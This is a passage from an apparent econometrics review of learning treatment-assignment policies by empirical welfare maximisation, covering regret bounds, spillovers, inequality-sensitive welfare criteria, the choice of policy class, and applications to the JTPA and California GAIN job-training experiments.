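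Ananth also shows why a planner might want to choose treatments for the whole village jointly. Suppose four households form a ring, and treatment helps a household by 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is treated and harms it by 1 otherwise. Treating two adjacent households raises the average outcome by 1/2. A rule applied to one household at a time must make the same decision for two households with the same neighbours, so it cannot treat only an adjacent pair, and its best option is to treat nobody.

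If neighbours did not affect each other, Ananth's upper bound would be of order

$$M\sqrt{\frac{d_N\ln Q}{n_1\,\gamma}},$$

where $Q$ is the number of feasible treatment lists and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability, in the pilot, of any exposure that matters for the target. This also assumes that no type of household is much more common in the target village than in the pilot. Spillovers add terms that shrink at the same rate in $n_1$, up to logarithms, if the expected number of neighbours stays bounded.

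The bound can be large because $\gamma$ can be very small. If a household's exposure consists of its own treatment, its number of neighbours and how many of them are treated, and a fair coin assigns treatment, $\gamma$ is only guaranteed to be at least $2^{-n_0}$. That value multiplies the bound by at least 32 for a target village of ten households and by at least 1,024 for one of twenty. Ananth's lower bound matches the upper bound in $n_1$ up to logarithms, but not in $n_0$. The lower bound also requires a policy class rich enough to treat several kinds of household independently of one another.

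### When the average is not the aim

Chen and You's seating rule for friendships illustrates how much the choice of criterion can matter. Their models predict that it would add 3.9 mutual friends per 100 students, with a 90% interval from −0.5 to 8.4, but would reduce low-achieving students' access to high-achieving friends. The same conflict arises with earnings. Suppose three policies lead to these earnings, in thousands of dollars, in four equally large groups:

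| Policy | Earnings in the four groups | Mean | Average of the lower earnings in a random pair | Mean of the worst-off quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 60 | **30** | 20 | 10 |
| B | 18, 22, 26, 46 | 28 | **22.5** | 18 |
| C | 20, 20, 22, 26 | 22 | 20.75 | **20** |

Each criterion leads to a different policy, but regret is still at most twice the largest estimation error over $\Pi$, because that inequality requires only that $\hat\pi$ maximises the estimate. The rest of the standard proof assumes that estimated welfare is an average of independent scores, and that the policy only determines which of a few fixed functions gives each person's score.

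Some unusual criteria keep this structure. Wang and colleagues maximise welfare in the worst case when the distribution of outcomes given covariates may change after the data were collected. They limit the change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. With a limit of 0.1, a job rate of 50% could fall to about 28%. The worst case applies separately at each $x$ and depends on the policy only through the action it chooses there. Welfare is therefore still an average of one fixed function per action, and the class does not become more complex. The functions themselves are harder to estimate, and they correct the estimates for bias to reach the rate $J(\Pi)/\sqrt n$. They also require that the lowest outcome is not too common. For a yes-or-no outcome and a limit of 0.1, more than 9.5% of people must succeed at every $x$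 under every action.

### Limited places

Suppose that only a share $b$ of the population can have the treatment and that, as Kitagawa and Tetenov assume, a lottery decides who gets it when too many people are eligible. Let $p(\pi)$ be the share of people whom a policy makes eligible and $g(\pi) = E[\tau(X)\pi(X)]$ the gain from treating all of them. The actual gain is

$$G(\pi)=g(\pi)\,\min\Big\{1,\frac b{p(\pi)}\Big\}.$$

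When places run short, this is $b$ times the average effect among those eligible, which is a ratio of two averages. With places for 20% of people, a rule that makes 20% of them eligible with an average effect of \$1,000 gains \$200 per person. A rule that makes 40% eligible with an average effect of \$800 would gain \$320 without the limit but gains only \$160 with it.

The standard proof breaks because one person's contribution now depends on how many others are eligible. The estimate $\widehat G(\pi)$, which puts the sample averages $\hat g$ and $\hat p$ into the formula, is not an average of independent scores and is generally biased. It is enough, though, to control the two averages separately. Since no effect exceeds $M$ in size, $|g(\pi)|$ is at most $M\,p(\pi)$. A few lines of algebra then give

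$$\big|\widehat G(\pi)-G(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \big|\hat g(\pi)-g(\pi)\big| + M\,\big|\hat p(\pi)-p(\pi)\big|.$$

Both errors on the right involve a fixed function times the policy: the score for $\hat g$ and the constant 1 for $\hat p$. The transfer lemma covers both, so regret is of order $(M/\kappa)\sqrt{v/n}$ at every sample size when the propensity score is known. With the short proof, the bound becomes

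$$2M\Big(\frac1\kappa+1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2S)}{n}},\qquad S=\Big(\frac{en}v\Big)^v.$$

This bound is at most 50% larger than the corresponding one without a capacity limit, and it does not depend on how scarce the places are. The argument that halved the earlier bound no longer applies, because the estimate for the best policy is now biased.

Ananth's limit is instead a hard cap on the number of treatments in each village. Because the cap is built into the policies, no lottery is needed and welfare is still an average.

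### Inequality and averages over pairs

The fourth column of the earnings table comes from drawing two people at random and recording the lower of their outcomes. For non-negative incomes, the average of this lower outcome equals the mean income times one minus the Gini coefficient, the most common measure of inequality. A planner who maximises this average will accept a lower mean if the distribution is sufficiently more equal.

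Let $\omega_\pi(Z_i)$ be person $i$'s inverse-probability weight if they received what $\pi$ would give them, and zero otherwise. An unbiased estimate of the criterion is

$$\widehat W(\pi)=\frac1{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\omega_\pi(Z_i)\,\omega_\pi(Z_j)\,\min(Y_i,Y_j).$$

Each person appears in many pairs, so the terms are not independent, and symmetrisation does not apply directly. Wassily Hoeffding's decomposition separates out a part that is an ordinary average. Write $Y^\pi$ for a random person's outcome under the policy and let $m_\pi(y) = E[\min(y,Y^\pi)]$. Then

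$$\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\omega_\pi(Z_i)\,m_\pi(Y_i)-W(\pi)\big]+R(\pi).$$

The remainder $R(\pi)$ is an average over pairs of people. Each term has mean zero if we fix either person and average over the other, so terms from different pairs are uncorrelated. Since there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, the remainder is of order $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$.

Neither part is a fixed function times a policy. In the main part, $m_\pi$ depends on how everybody else would fare under $\pi$, so the transfer lemma does not apply and the proof needs a new complexity argument. If two policies disagree about a share $h$ of the population, their functions $m_\pi$ differ by at most $Mh$ at any $y$. A cover of the policies therefore gives a cover of the functions in the main part, and chaining works as before.

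For the remainder we can count assignments. Any $r$ pairs involve at most $2r$ people, to whom $\Pi$ can give at most $(2er/v)^v$ different assignments. This is less than $2^r$ once $r$ reaches $5v$, so the functions of pairs have VC-subgraph dimension below $5v$. A version of chaining for pairs then bounds the remainder over the whole class. With a known propensity score, regret is at most a universal constant times

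$$\frac M\kappa\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac M{\kappa^2}\,\frac vn.$$

The rate is the usual one, but weak overlap does more harm in small samples because each pair involves a product of two weights. At $\kappa = 0.05$ and $v = 5$, the second term is larger than the first until $n$ reaches 2,000.

No method can improve on the $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate here either. If outcomes take only two values that are $M$ apart, the criterion equals the lower value plus $Mp^2$, where $p$ is the share of people with the higher outcome. In the hard populations built from noisy labels, the share $p_1$ under the best policy and the share $p_2$ under any other policy add up to at least 1. Since $p_1^2-p_2^2 = (p_1-p_2)(p_1+p_2)$, regret is at least as large as it is for the mean, and the lower bound of $\tfrac18M\sqrt{v/n}$ still holds.

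### The worst-off share

The α-expected welfare of Fan and colleagues is the average outcome among the worst-off share $\alpha$ of people under the policy. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the margin condition. The criterion equals the mean outcome at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the lowest outcome as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

Who counts as worst off depends on the policy, so again one person's contribution depends on everyone else. The usual way round this is to write the criterion as a maximum over possible cut-offs $u$ in the range of outcomes:

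$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\max_u\Big\{u-\frac1\alpha\,E\big[(u-Y^\pi)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. For policy A in the table and $\alpha = 1/4$, the cut-off $u = 15$ leaves only the group with earnings of 10 below it, by 5, and gives $15-4\times5/4 = 10$. For a fixed $u$, the expression inside the braces is a plain average again. But the best $u$ varies with the policy, and the transfer lemma requires functions that do not.

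Slicing the outcomes removes this obstacle. The expected shortfall below $u$ is the area under the distribution function up to $u$:

$$E\big[(u-Y^\pi)_+\big]=\int_{y_{\min}}^{u}P(Y^\pi\le s)\,ds.$$

For each fixed $s$, the estimate of $P(Y^\pi\le s)$ averages $\omega_\pi(Z_i)$ over the sample, counting only people with $Y_i \le s$. This is a fixed function selected by the policy, so the class has dimension at most $v$, and the largest error over $\Pi$ is of order $(1/\kappa)\sqrt{v/n}$. Integrating over an outcome range of length $M$ covers every cut-off at once. With a known propensity score, regret is therefore at most of order

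$$\frac M{\alpha\,\kappa}\sqrt{\frac vn}$$

at every sample size. Fan and colleagues also start from the formula with a maximum. They correct their estimates for bias, and their regret bounds hold in large samples.

The factor $1/\alpha$ is larger than necessary. Only about a share $\alpha$ of people fall below the relevant cut-off, so the variance of the estimated shortfall is small when $\alpha$ is small. The variance-scaled inequalities used with the margin condition would therefore reduce the factor to about $1/\sqrt\alpha$ in large samples, up to logarithmic factors. The same factor would arise if only the worst-off people carried information, so that a sample of 1,000 had an effective size of 100 when $\alpha = 0.1$.

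A small $\alpha$ can also make the criterion useless for yes-or-no outcomes. If at least 10% of people stay jobless under every policy in $\Pi$, the worst-off tenth are always jobless, so all the policies tie.

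## Choosing how rich the policy class should be

Every regret bound so far takes the policy class $\Pi$ as given and compares the learned policy with the best one in it. If $\Pi$ contains only "treat nobody", the learned policy therefore has zero regret in every population, however many people the treatment would help. Kitagawa and Tetenov acknowledge in a footnote that their criterion leaves out the welfare a planner might gain from a richer class.

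To include that welfare, we can measure the loss against the first-best policy $\pi_{FB}$ and split it in two:

$$W(\pi_{FB})-E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] = \underbrace{W(\pi_{FB})-W^*_\Pi}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{W^*_\Pi-E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Estimation error is the regret discussed in the earlier sections. Approximation error depends on the class and the population, and more data do not reduce it. Enlarging $\Pi$ never raises approximation error, but it usually raises estimation error.

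Suppose a course raises annual earnings by \$1,000 for applicants aged 25 to 40, who make up 40% of the total. It lowers earnings by \$500 for younger applicants (20%) and older ones (40%).

| Policy class | VC dimension | Gain per head of its best policy | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone or no one | 1 | \$100 | \$300 |
| One age cut-off, either direction | 2 | \$300 | \$100 |
| One age interval | 2 | \$400 | \$0 |
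| Union of ten age intervals | 20 | \$400 | \$0 |

Moving from a cut-off to an interval gains \$100 and leaves the regret bound unchanged, because both classes have $v = 2$. Moving from one interval to ten gains nothing more and makes the bound 3.2 times as large. Choosing the best class from this table requires knowing the treatment effects, and a planner who knew them would not need to learn a policy.

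### Coarse and fine groupings

Manski studied this trade-off for rules that decide separately for each group of people. The planner can treat every covariate cell as its own group or merge cells into larger groups, and Manski measured regret against the best rule that uses every cell. Suppose that the experiment samples each cell in proportion to its share of the population and treats half its members. If $p_g$ is the population share of group $g$, the bound in Opocher's review simplifies to

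$$M\sum_g p_g\,\rho_g \;+\; e^{-1/2}M\sum_g\sqrt{\frac{p_g}{n}}.$$

The first term is approximation error. Here $\rho_g$ is the smaller side's share of group $g$ when the group's cells are divided into two sides as equal in size as possible. In the worst population, treatment raises outcomes by $M$ on one side and lowers them by $M$ on the other, so a single decision for the group is wrong for at least a share $\rho_g$ of it. The second term is estimation error, which falls when the planner merges cells.

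If 20 cells of equal size are merged in pairs, every $\rho_g$ equals 1/2, so worst-case regret is at least $M/2$ even with unlimited data. With separate decisions, the first term is zero, and an experiment with only 40 people, one treated and one untreated in each cell, reduces the second to $0.43M$. Under the minimax criterion, the planner should therefore decide separately for each cell, even with only two observations in each.

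Merging does less harm if one cell is small. If a group consists of two cells with 95% and 5% of its people, $\rho_g$ is 0.05, and the bound favours separate decisions only when the sample exceeds 211 people, about eleven of them in the small cell.

Stoye's exact results show that if treatment effects can vary arbitrarily between covariate cells, merging cells is never minimax optimal. The same results led to the advice to ignore the data when covariates are continuous.

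Few analysts would split a sample so finely in practice. The minimax criterion recommends it because, in the worst-case population, the cells that the planner merged have the largest possible effects with opposite signs. It is more useful to consider how large the approximation error is in the actual population, which the data contain some information about.

### Penalised welfare maximisation

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan use the data to choose among classes $\Pi_1 \subset \Pi_2 \subset \dots$, each with a finite VC dimension $v_k$. They cannot choose by estimated welfare alone, because they would always pick the richest class. A larger class contains every policy in the smaller ones, so its highest estimated welfare is never lower.

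Their method, penalised welfare maximisation, first finds the EWM policy $\hat\pi_k$ in each class. It then picks the class with the highest value of

$$\widehat W(\hat\pi_k) - C_n(k) - \sqrt{\frac kn}.$$

The ideal penalty $C_n(k)$ would be $\widehat W(\hat\pi_k)-W(\hat\pi_k)$, the amount by which overfitting inflates the estimate. True welfare is unknown, so Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan offer two substitutes that don't require knowing $v_k$.

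To compute the holdout penalty, the analyst splits the sample in two, finds each $\hat\pi_k$ on the first part, and estimates its welfare again on the second. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan recommend making the first part large and use three quarters of the sample. The penalty is the first welfare estimate minus the second, so apart from the small term $\sqrt{k/n}$, the method chooses the policy with the highest estimated welfare on the second part.

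The Rademacher penalty uses the whole sample for both steps. It is

$$C_n(k) = E_\sigma\left[\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_k}\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\Gamma_i\,\pi(X_i)\right],$$

where the expectation is over random signs $\sigma_i$ with the data held fixed. By the symmetrisation argument, its average over samples is at least as large as the average overfitting. To compute it, an analyst has to attach random signs to the scores, solve the EWM problem again, and repeat this many times for every class. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan consider that impractical for most classes of interest.

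The term $\sqrt{k/n}$ allows for infinitely many classes, so a finite list does not need it. What the term amounts to depends on the units of the outcome. With 1,000 people and $k = 5$, it is about 0.07, which means seven cents if the outcome is earnings in dollars but seven percentage points if the outcome is having a job.

For either penalty, their main theorem states that

$$W^*_\Pi-E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \inf_k\left\{E\big[C_n(k)\big]+\big(W^*_\Pi-W^*_{\Pi_k}\big)+\sqrt{\frac kn}\right\}+\frac{c}{\sqrt n}.$$

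Here $\Pi$ is the full class that the sequence approximates, and $c$ depends on $M$, $\kappa$ and the kind of penalty. The average penalty is at most a constant times $(M/\kappa)\sqrt{v_k/n}$. Statisticians call the regret bound an oracle inequality, because the method does almost as well as an analyst who knew in advance which class gave the best balance.

For a holdout sample and a list of $J$ classes, the proof is short. Let $m$ people be in the first part of the sample and $r$ in the second, and write $\widehat W_r$ for welfare estimated on the second part. Once the first part is fixed, $\hat\pi_1,\dots,\hat\pi_J$ are just $J$ fixed policies. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest $\widehat W_r$ among them, so for every $k$

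$$W(\hat\pi_k)-W(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[W(\hat\pi_k)-\widehat W_r(\hat\pi_k)\big]+\max_{j\le J}\big[\widehat W_r(\hat\pi_j)-W(\hat\pi_j)\big].$$

The first bracket averages to zero. The maximum involves only $J$ errors, each an average of $r$ independent terms from an interval of length $M/\kappa$. The argument behind Massart's lemma bounds its expectation by

$$\frac M\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln J}{2r}}.$$

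If a fair coin assigns treatment to 1,000 people and a quarter of them are held out to choose among ten policy classes, the choice adds at most $0.14M$ to regret. With a hundred classes, it adds at most $0.19M$. Fitting on the remaining 750 people instead of all 1,000 also raises the short bound on estimation error, from $0.50M$ to $0.57M$ for $v = 5$.

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan tested the holdout version of penalised welfare maximisation in a simulation with five covariates, of which only two were useful for assigning treatment. The policy classes were threshold rules on zero to five covariates. The method had lower regret than EWM on all five covariates at every sample size. The average improvement was 4%, compared with 6% for an analyst who knew in advance to use two covariates.

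### Monotone rules

The class of scholarship rules whose required grade average rises with parental income has infinite VC dimension, because it can shatter arbitrarily large sets of students whose grades rise with their parents' income. Yet the class may well contain the first-best policy. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan show that it does if abler students gain more from a scholarship, and if high grades and low parental income are both signs of ability.

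A sequence of smaller classes approximates the full class. Each contains policies with rising boundaries made of $T$ straight pieces, and $T$ doubles from one class to the next. Both covariates are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and their joint density is assumed never to exceed $A$. A class with infinite VC dimension requires some restriction of this kind.

We can bound the approximation error by joining the heights of the best rising boundary at $T+1$ equally spaced incomes with straight lines. Between two neighbouring incomes, both boundaries lie in a rectangle of width $1/T$ whose height is the boundary's rise there. The straight line is the rectangle's diagonal, so the area between the boundaries is at most half the rectangle. The rises add up to at most 1, so the total area is at most $1/(2T)$. The two rules therefore differ on at most a share $A/(2T)$ of students, and since no effect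 exceeds $M$, the approximation error is at most $AM/(2T)$.

The approximating class has $v = T+1$, so its estimation error is at most of order $(M/\kappa)\sqrt{T/n}$. The approximation and estimation errors balance when $T$ is of order $n^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order $n^{-1/3}$. With uniform covariates, treatment assigned by a fair coin and the short bound for estimation error, the total bound is smallest at three pieces for 1,000 students ($0.62M$) and at 24 pieces for a million students ($0.07M$). An analyst would need to know $A$ to choose $T$ this way, but penalised welfare maximisation attains the same rate without knowing $A$.

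Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove a slower rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for EWM over all monotone rules at once. They do not claim that either rate is the best possible, and they leave open whether penalisation really helps here.

### Classes that grow with the sample

A planner can also fix in advance how the class will grow. Suppose $v$ grows like $n^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The bound of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ then slows to

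$$n^{-\frac{1-\lambda}2}.$$

If the VC dimension $v$ grows in proportion to $n^\lambda$, where $n$ is the sample size, halving the regret bound takes four times as many people when $\lambda = 0$, eight times when $\lambda = 1/3$ and sixteen times when $\lambda = 1/2$. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that the lower bound depends on $v$ in the same way, so EWM remains minimax rate-optimal. The slower rate need not mean lower welfare, because the best welfare attainable in each larger class is at least as high as in the last.

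The right $\lambda$ depends on how fast approximation error falls, which the planner seldom knows. For monotone rules, the calculation above gave $\lambda = 1/3$. If the boundary were in fact a straight line, the right choice would be $\lambda = 0$.

The VC dimension $v$ must grow more slowly when the scores are estimated. With doubly robust scores, Athey and Wager's guarantee allows $v$ to grow like $n^\beta$ only if $\beta$ is below 1/2 and no larger than either $\zeta_m$ or $\zeta_e$, the convergence rates of the outcome and propensity models. If $\zeta_m = 0.2$, for example, $v$ can grow no faster than $n^{0.2}$, however accurate the propensity model is.

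For decision trees, Athey and Wager suggest a depth of $\beta\log_2 n$ with $\beta$ below 1. Such a tree has about $n^\beta$ leaves and a VC dimension at least that large, so their own condition requires $\beta$ below 1/2. The depth can then grow by less than one level each time the sample quadruples.

Penalised welfare maximisation also works with an estimated propensity score, but Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's bound then has an extra term for the score's average error, as the EWM bound does. Opocher reports that later work greatly reduces this term. Fang, Xi and Xie (2025) use cross-fitted doubly robust scores and allow several treatments. Ponomarev and Shi (2026) combine such scores with sample splitting for two treatments and prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants.

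### Automatic selection for nonlinear welfare

*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* extends class selection to criteria that are not averages of individual outcomes. Examples include the average income of the poorer half of the population divided by the overall average, and the ratio of the 90th to the 50th percentile of income, which the planner wants to reduce. These criteria depend on the policy through quantities like the median, which also have to be estimated.

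The method replaces the single holdout sample with cross-validation, so the choice depends less on one random split. It divides the $n$ people into a fixed number of folds. For each class $\Pi_k$ and each fold, it learns a policy from the other folds and estimates that policy's welfare on the fold left out. It averages each class's estimates over the folds, subtracts $\ln k/\sqrt n$, and selects the class with the highest result. From the policies learned in that class, it keeps the one with the highest estimated welfare on the fold left out when learning it.

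The paper warns against learning the policy again from the full sample once the class has been selected. The selected class performed well with policies learned from part of the data, so without further conditions the guarantee may not hold for a policy learned from all of it.

The resulting oracle inequality again has an approximation error, an estimation error and a small term for selecting the class. The paper also proves a version that holds for nearly every sample. For the hundredth class, the selection term $\ln k/\sqrt n$ is $4.6/\sqrt n$, while Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's $\sqrt{k/n}$ is $10/\sqrt n$.

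Selection extends easily to nonlinear criteria because it compares only a few fixed policies, as in the holdout proof. The welfare estimate has to be accurate for each policy separately, with large errors exponentially unlikely. Bounding the estimation error within a class is harder because it requires controlling the error for all policies at once, so the paper assumes that $v/n$ tends to zero. The propensity score can come from a machine-learning model, and the method reduces that model's bias by reweighting people. These inequalities hold only for sufficiently large samples, unlike the bounds for EWM with a known propensity score.

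### The distribution of the covariates

VC dimension doesn't depend on who is in the population, so the $v$ points that a class shatters may resemble no real applicants. Athey and Wager call their covering numbers "purely geometric" for the same reason. Ignoring the population is a partly reasonable objection to choosing classes by VC dimension, because an analyst can see the covariates in the sample, although the treatment effects are hidden.

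Monotone rules show how much this can matter. They shatter a set of students only if incomes and grades rise together throughout it. If the covariates are uniform on the square, $k$ given students form such a chain with probability $1/k!$. By the stronger form of the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class picks out at most as many subsets of the sample as it shatters, so the expected number of subsets is at most

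$$\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk\frac1{k!} \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{n^{k/2}}{k!}\right)^2 \;\le\; e^{2\sqrt n}.$$

For 1,000 students this is about $e^{63}$, compared with $e^{693}$ for all subsets. Substituting the general expression into the short proof bounds the regret of EWM over all monotone rules by $2(M/\kappa)\,n^{-1/4}$. This is Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's rate with an explicit constant.

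Chaining improves the rate further. A grid of $T$ rows and $T$ columns divides the square into equal cells. A rising boundary passes through fewer than $2T$ cells, so some staircase along the grid lines differs from it only on an area of at most $2/T$, and there are at most $4^T$ staircases. The logarithm of the covering number at radius $\varepsilon$ is therefore of order $1/\varepsilon$ in Hamming distance and $1/\varepsilon^2$ in root mean square distance. The entropy integral then diverges only logarithmically, so stopping the chain at a suitable radius gives regret of order $\ln n/\sqrt n$.

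If the covariate density is bounded, infinite VC dimension increases EWM's regret bound by at most a logarithmic factor. The approximating classes contain only monotone rules, so the same estimation bound applies to them, and penalised welfare maximisation attains this rate too. The rates of $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/3}$ result from the methods of proof, so they give no reason to prefer one method to the other. The choice of three pieces for 1,000 students is also likely to be too cautious, because it assumed that estimation error keeps growing like $\sqrt T$.

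Rademacher complexity adjusts automatically to the covariates and the size of the scores. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan call it a finer measure than VC dimension. Suppose a fair coin assigns treatment to 1,000 people with outcomes of $\pm M/2$. For the rules "treat if $x$ is at least $t$", the Rademacher penalty is about $0.05M$, while the short bound based on $v = 1$ is $0.25M$. VC dimension is still useful for planning a study, before there are data to compute a penalty from.

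Data-dependent penalties also lead to guarantees that depend on the sample drawn, which Opocher found missing from average regret. With the same 1,000 people, Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's inequality implies that, in at least 95% of samples, the true gain from the EWM policy in a given class is at least its estimated gain minus the Rademacher penalty minus $0.23M$. If the analyst instead holds out 250 people to estimate the gain, the lower bound is the estimated gain minus $0.15M$, with no penalty, but the policy is learned from only 750 people.

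## What the bounds say about two job-training programmes

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied EWM to an experiment on services under the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). The experiment randomly made two thirds of applicants eligible for training, job-search help and other services for 18 months, and recorded everyone's earnings for 30 months. The sample has 11,204 people aged 22 or over.

The policies use years of schooling and earnings in the year before the programme. Kitagawa and Tetenov leave out race, sex and age because policymakers usually cannot use them. Officials can generally verify schooling and past earnings, which matters because the estimates would no longer apply if applicants could alter their characteristics to qualify. The treatment is eligibility rather than attendance, since a planner cannot control who attends.

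The table shows the estimated gain per person in the population relative to making nobody eligible, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns subtract the average cost of the services, \$774, for each eligible person.

| Rule | Share eligible | Gain, ignoring cost | Share eligible, with cost | Gain, net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | \$1,157 (513 to 1,801) | 100% | \$385 (−259 to 1,028) |
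| EWM, quadrant rules | 93% | \$1,277 (519 to 2,034) | 83% | \$687 (−71 to 1,445) |
| EWM, linear rules | 90% | \$1,408 (592 to 2,225) | 90% | \$712 (−107 to 1,532) |
| Plug-in, linear regression | 100% | \$1,157 | 96% | \$466 |
| Plug-in, nonparametric | 82% | \$1,867 | 69% | \$1,257 |

The two linear methods lead to different conclusions about who benefits. The regression predicts larger effects for people with higher past earnings, while the linear EWM rule gives past earnings a negative weight. The nonparametric rule has the highest estimate by far, but it treats people in scattered patches of the covariate space, which would be hard to write into a public programme.

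Once costs count, all three intervals include zero. The data therefore leave open whether any of these programmes would pay for itself.

The case for targeting is also weaker than it looks in the table. The linear rule's \$251 advantage over treating everyone comes entirely from the 10% of people it leaves out, so their estimated average effect is about −\$2,500. The interval for treating everyone implies a standard error of \$329. If outcomes are equally noisy throughout the sample, the standard error for a comparison involving only 10% of people is $\sqrt{0.1}\times329$, or \$104. An advantage of 2.4 standard errors would be fairly strong evidence if the group had been fixed in advance, but EWM selected this group from a huge number of others because its estimate was low.

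### Why richer classes look better in the sample

The same search inflates the estimated gains. The highest of several noisy estimates is on average at least as high as the largest true value, so

$$E\big[\widehat W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\ge\; W^*_\Pi \;\ge\; E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big].$$

EWM's estimate of the learned policy's welfare is therefore too high, on average, by at least the policy's regret. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that this bias grows with the complexity of the policy class.

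Both EWM classes include "treat everyone", so their estimated gains had to be at least as large as the gain from that policy, which is \$1,157 in this sample. The nonparametric rule does not maximise estimated welfare directly, but it treats people wherever nearby outcomes in the sample favoured treatment, and its gain is then estimated from the same outcomes. Its estimated gain of \$1,867 is therefore probably the most inflated figure in the table, which gives no confidence interval for it.

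The intervals for the EWM rules account for the search over policies. Kitagawa and Tetenov resample the data many times and, in each resample, record the largest change in estimated gain for any policy in the class. The half-width of the interval is the 95th percentile of these changes, which is \$644 for treating everyone, \$758 for quadrant rules and \$817 for linear rules. Quadrant and linear rules both have $v = 3$, so VC dimension does not explain the difference between their half-widths.

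These half-widths also give a bound on regret, because regret is at most twice the largest estimation error in the class. In about 95% of large samples, regret is at most roughly \$1,500 for quadrant rules and \$1,600 for linear rules. Both limits exceed the rules' estimated gains.

### The regret bounds at 11,204 people

With $v = 3$ and $n = 11{,}204$, $\sqrt{v/n}$ is 0.0164. Two thirds of applicants were eligible, so $\kappa = 1/3$. The constant in Theorem 2.1 is about 78 if the unspecified constant in its covering bound equals 1, and the theorem then gives

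$$78\times3\times0.0164\,M \approx 3.8M.$$

A bound above $M$ is uninformative, and it would take about 164,000 people to bring this one below $M$.

The short proof has the worse rate but the smaller constant. With $S = (en/v)^v$, $\ln(2S)$ is 28.4, and the bound is

$$2\times3\,M\sqrt{\frac{2\times28.4}{11{,}204}} \approx 0.43M.$$

Theorem 2.2 gives a lower bound of $0.0296\times0.0164\,M$, or about $0.0005M$. To convert these figures to dollars, suppose the highest earner made \$20,000 a year, or \$50,000 over the 30 months.

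| Bound on worst-case regret | Share of $M$ | If $M$ is \$50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, Theorem 2.1 | 3.8 | \$191,000 |
| Upper, short proof | 0.43 | \$21,300 |
| Upper, short proof without the avoidable factor 2 | 0.21 | \$10,500 |
| Upper, the same with the sharper overlap factor | 0.15 | \$7,500 |
| Lower, sharper constant from classification | 0.003 | \$140 |
| Lower, Theorem 2.2 | 0.0005 | \$24 |

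Even the best upper bound is more than five times the linear rule's estimated gain. Reducing the bound to \$251, the linear rule's estimated advantage over treating everyone, would take a sample of about 18 million people. The theorems establish how regret scales with $v$ and $n$, but at the actual sample size they do not give a guarantee a planner could use.

One reason is that the bounds depend on the range of outcomes, which a single high earner can determine. The short proof can use their spread instead. It attaches random signs to the scores of the people each policy treats. Replacing $\pi(x)$ by $\pi(x)-1/2$ changes this signed sum by the same amount for every policy, and that amount averages to zero, but it halves the length of the vectors in the proof. If the average effect is small compared with a typical score, the bound becomes

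$$W^*_\Pi-E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \text{se}\times\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

where se is the standard error of the estimated effect of treating everyone, and $N$ is the number of different sets of people in the sample that the policies can treat.

For the JTPA data, se is \$329. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds $N$ by about $10^{12}$, which gives a regret bound of about \$2,400. For quadrant rules, we can also count the sets directly. With 13 levels of schooling and four combinations of directions, there are at most about 630,000 sets, which lowers the bound to \$1,700.

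That is much lower than \$191,000, and calculating it takes little more than the standard error of an average effect, which most evaluations report. It is still higher than any EWM gain in the table. An experiment large enough to show that a programme works on average can be far too small to guarantee that a learned policy is close to the best one.

### California's GAIN programme

California's Greater Avenues for Independence programme (GAIN) began in 1986 and gave welfare recipients education and help finding work. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation evaluated it with a randomised experiment from 1988 to 1993. Athey and Wager use data on 19,170 people from four counties, with 28 covariates, including ten quarters of past earnings. The outcome is average quarterly income over the nine years after randomisation.

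Each county ran its own trial, and the share of people treated ranged from 50% to 86%. Athey and Wager pool the counties and ignore county membership, which turns the experiment into an observational study with confounding. The raw difference between treated and untreated people is \$208 per quarter. A doubly robust estimate that adjusts for the covariates is \$141, close to the \$146 they get using each county's true treatment share. Adjusting for the covariates therefore seems to remove most of the confounding.

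The cost of treatment is set at \$140, about equal to the average effect, so treating everyone gains almost nothing. A policy can do well only by selecting people who benefit more than average. The learned policies are decision trees of depth 1 or 2, fitted with either inverse-probability or doubly robust scores. The plug-in rule treats everyone whose estimated effect exceeds the cost.

Each method is evaluated by ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows the estimated improvement over random assignment in dollars per quarter, plus or minus one standard error.

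| Method | With estimated propensities | With true county shares |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule | 77 ± 26 | 63 ± 28 |
| Inverse-probability tree, depth 1 | 65 ± 26 | 48 ± 28 |
| Inverse-probability tree, depth 2 | 43 ± 26 | 29 ± 28 |
| Doubly robust tree, depth 1 | 68 ± 26 | 50 ± 28 |
| Doubly robust tree, depth 2 | 91 ± 26 | 80 ± 28 |

Athey and Wager's measure is the average of $(2\pi(X)-1)$ times the treatment effect net of cost. It compares a policy with one that makes the opposite choice for every person, so it is twice the policy's gain over assigning treatment by coin flip. The best tree's gain over a coin flip is about \$45 per quarter, half its value on this measure.

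Because the evaluation uses new people, a richer class can do worse than a simpler one, which could never happen in the sample used for learning. With inverse-probability scores, depth-2 trees did worse than depth-1 trees.

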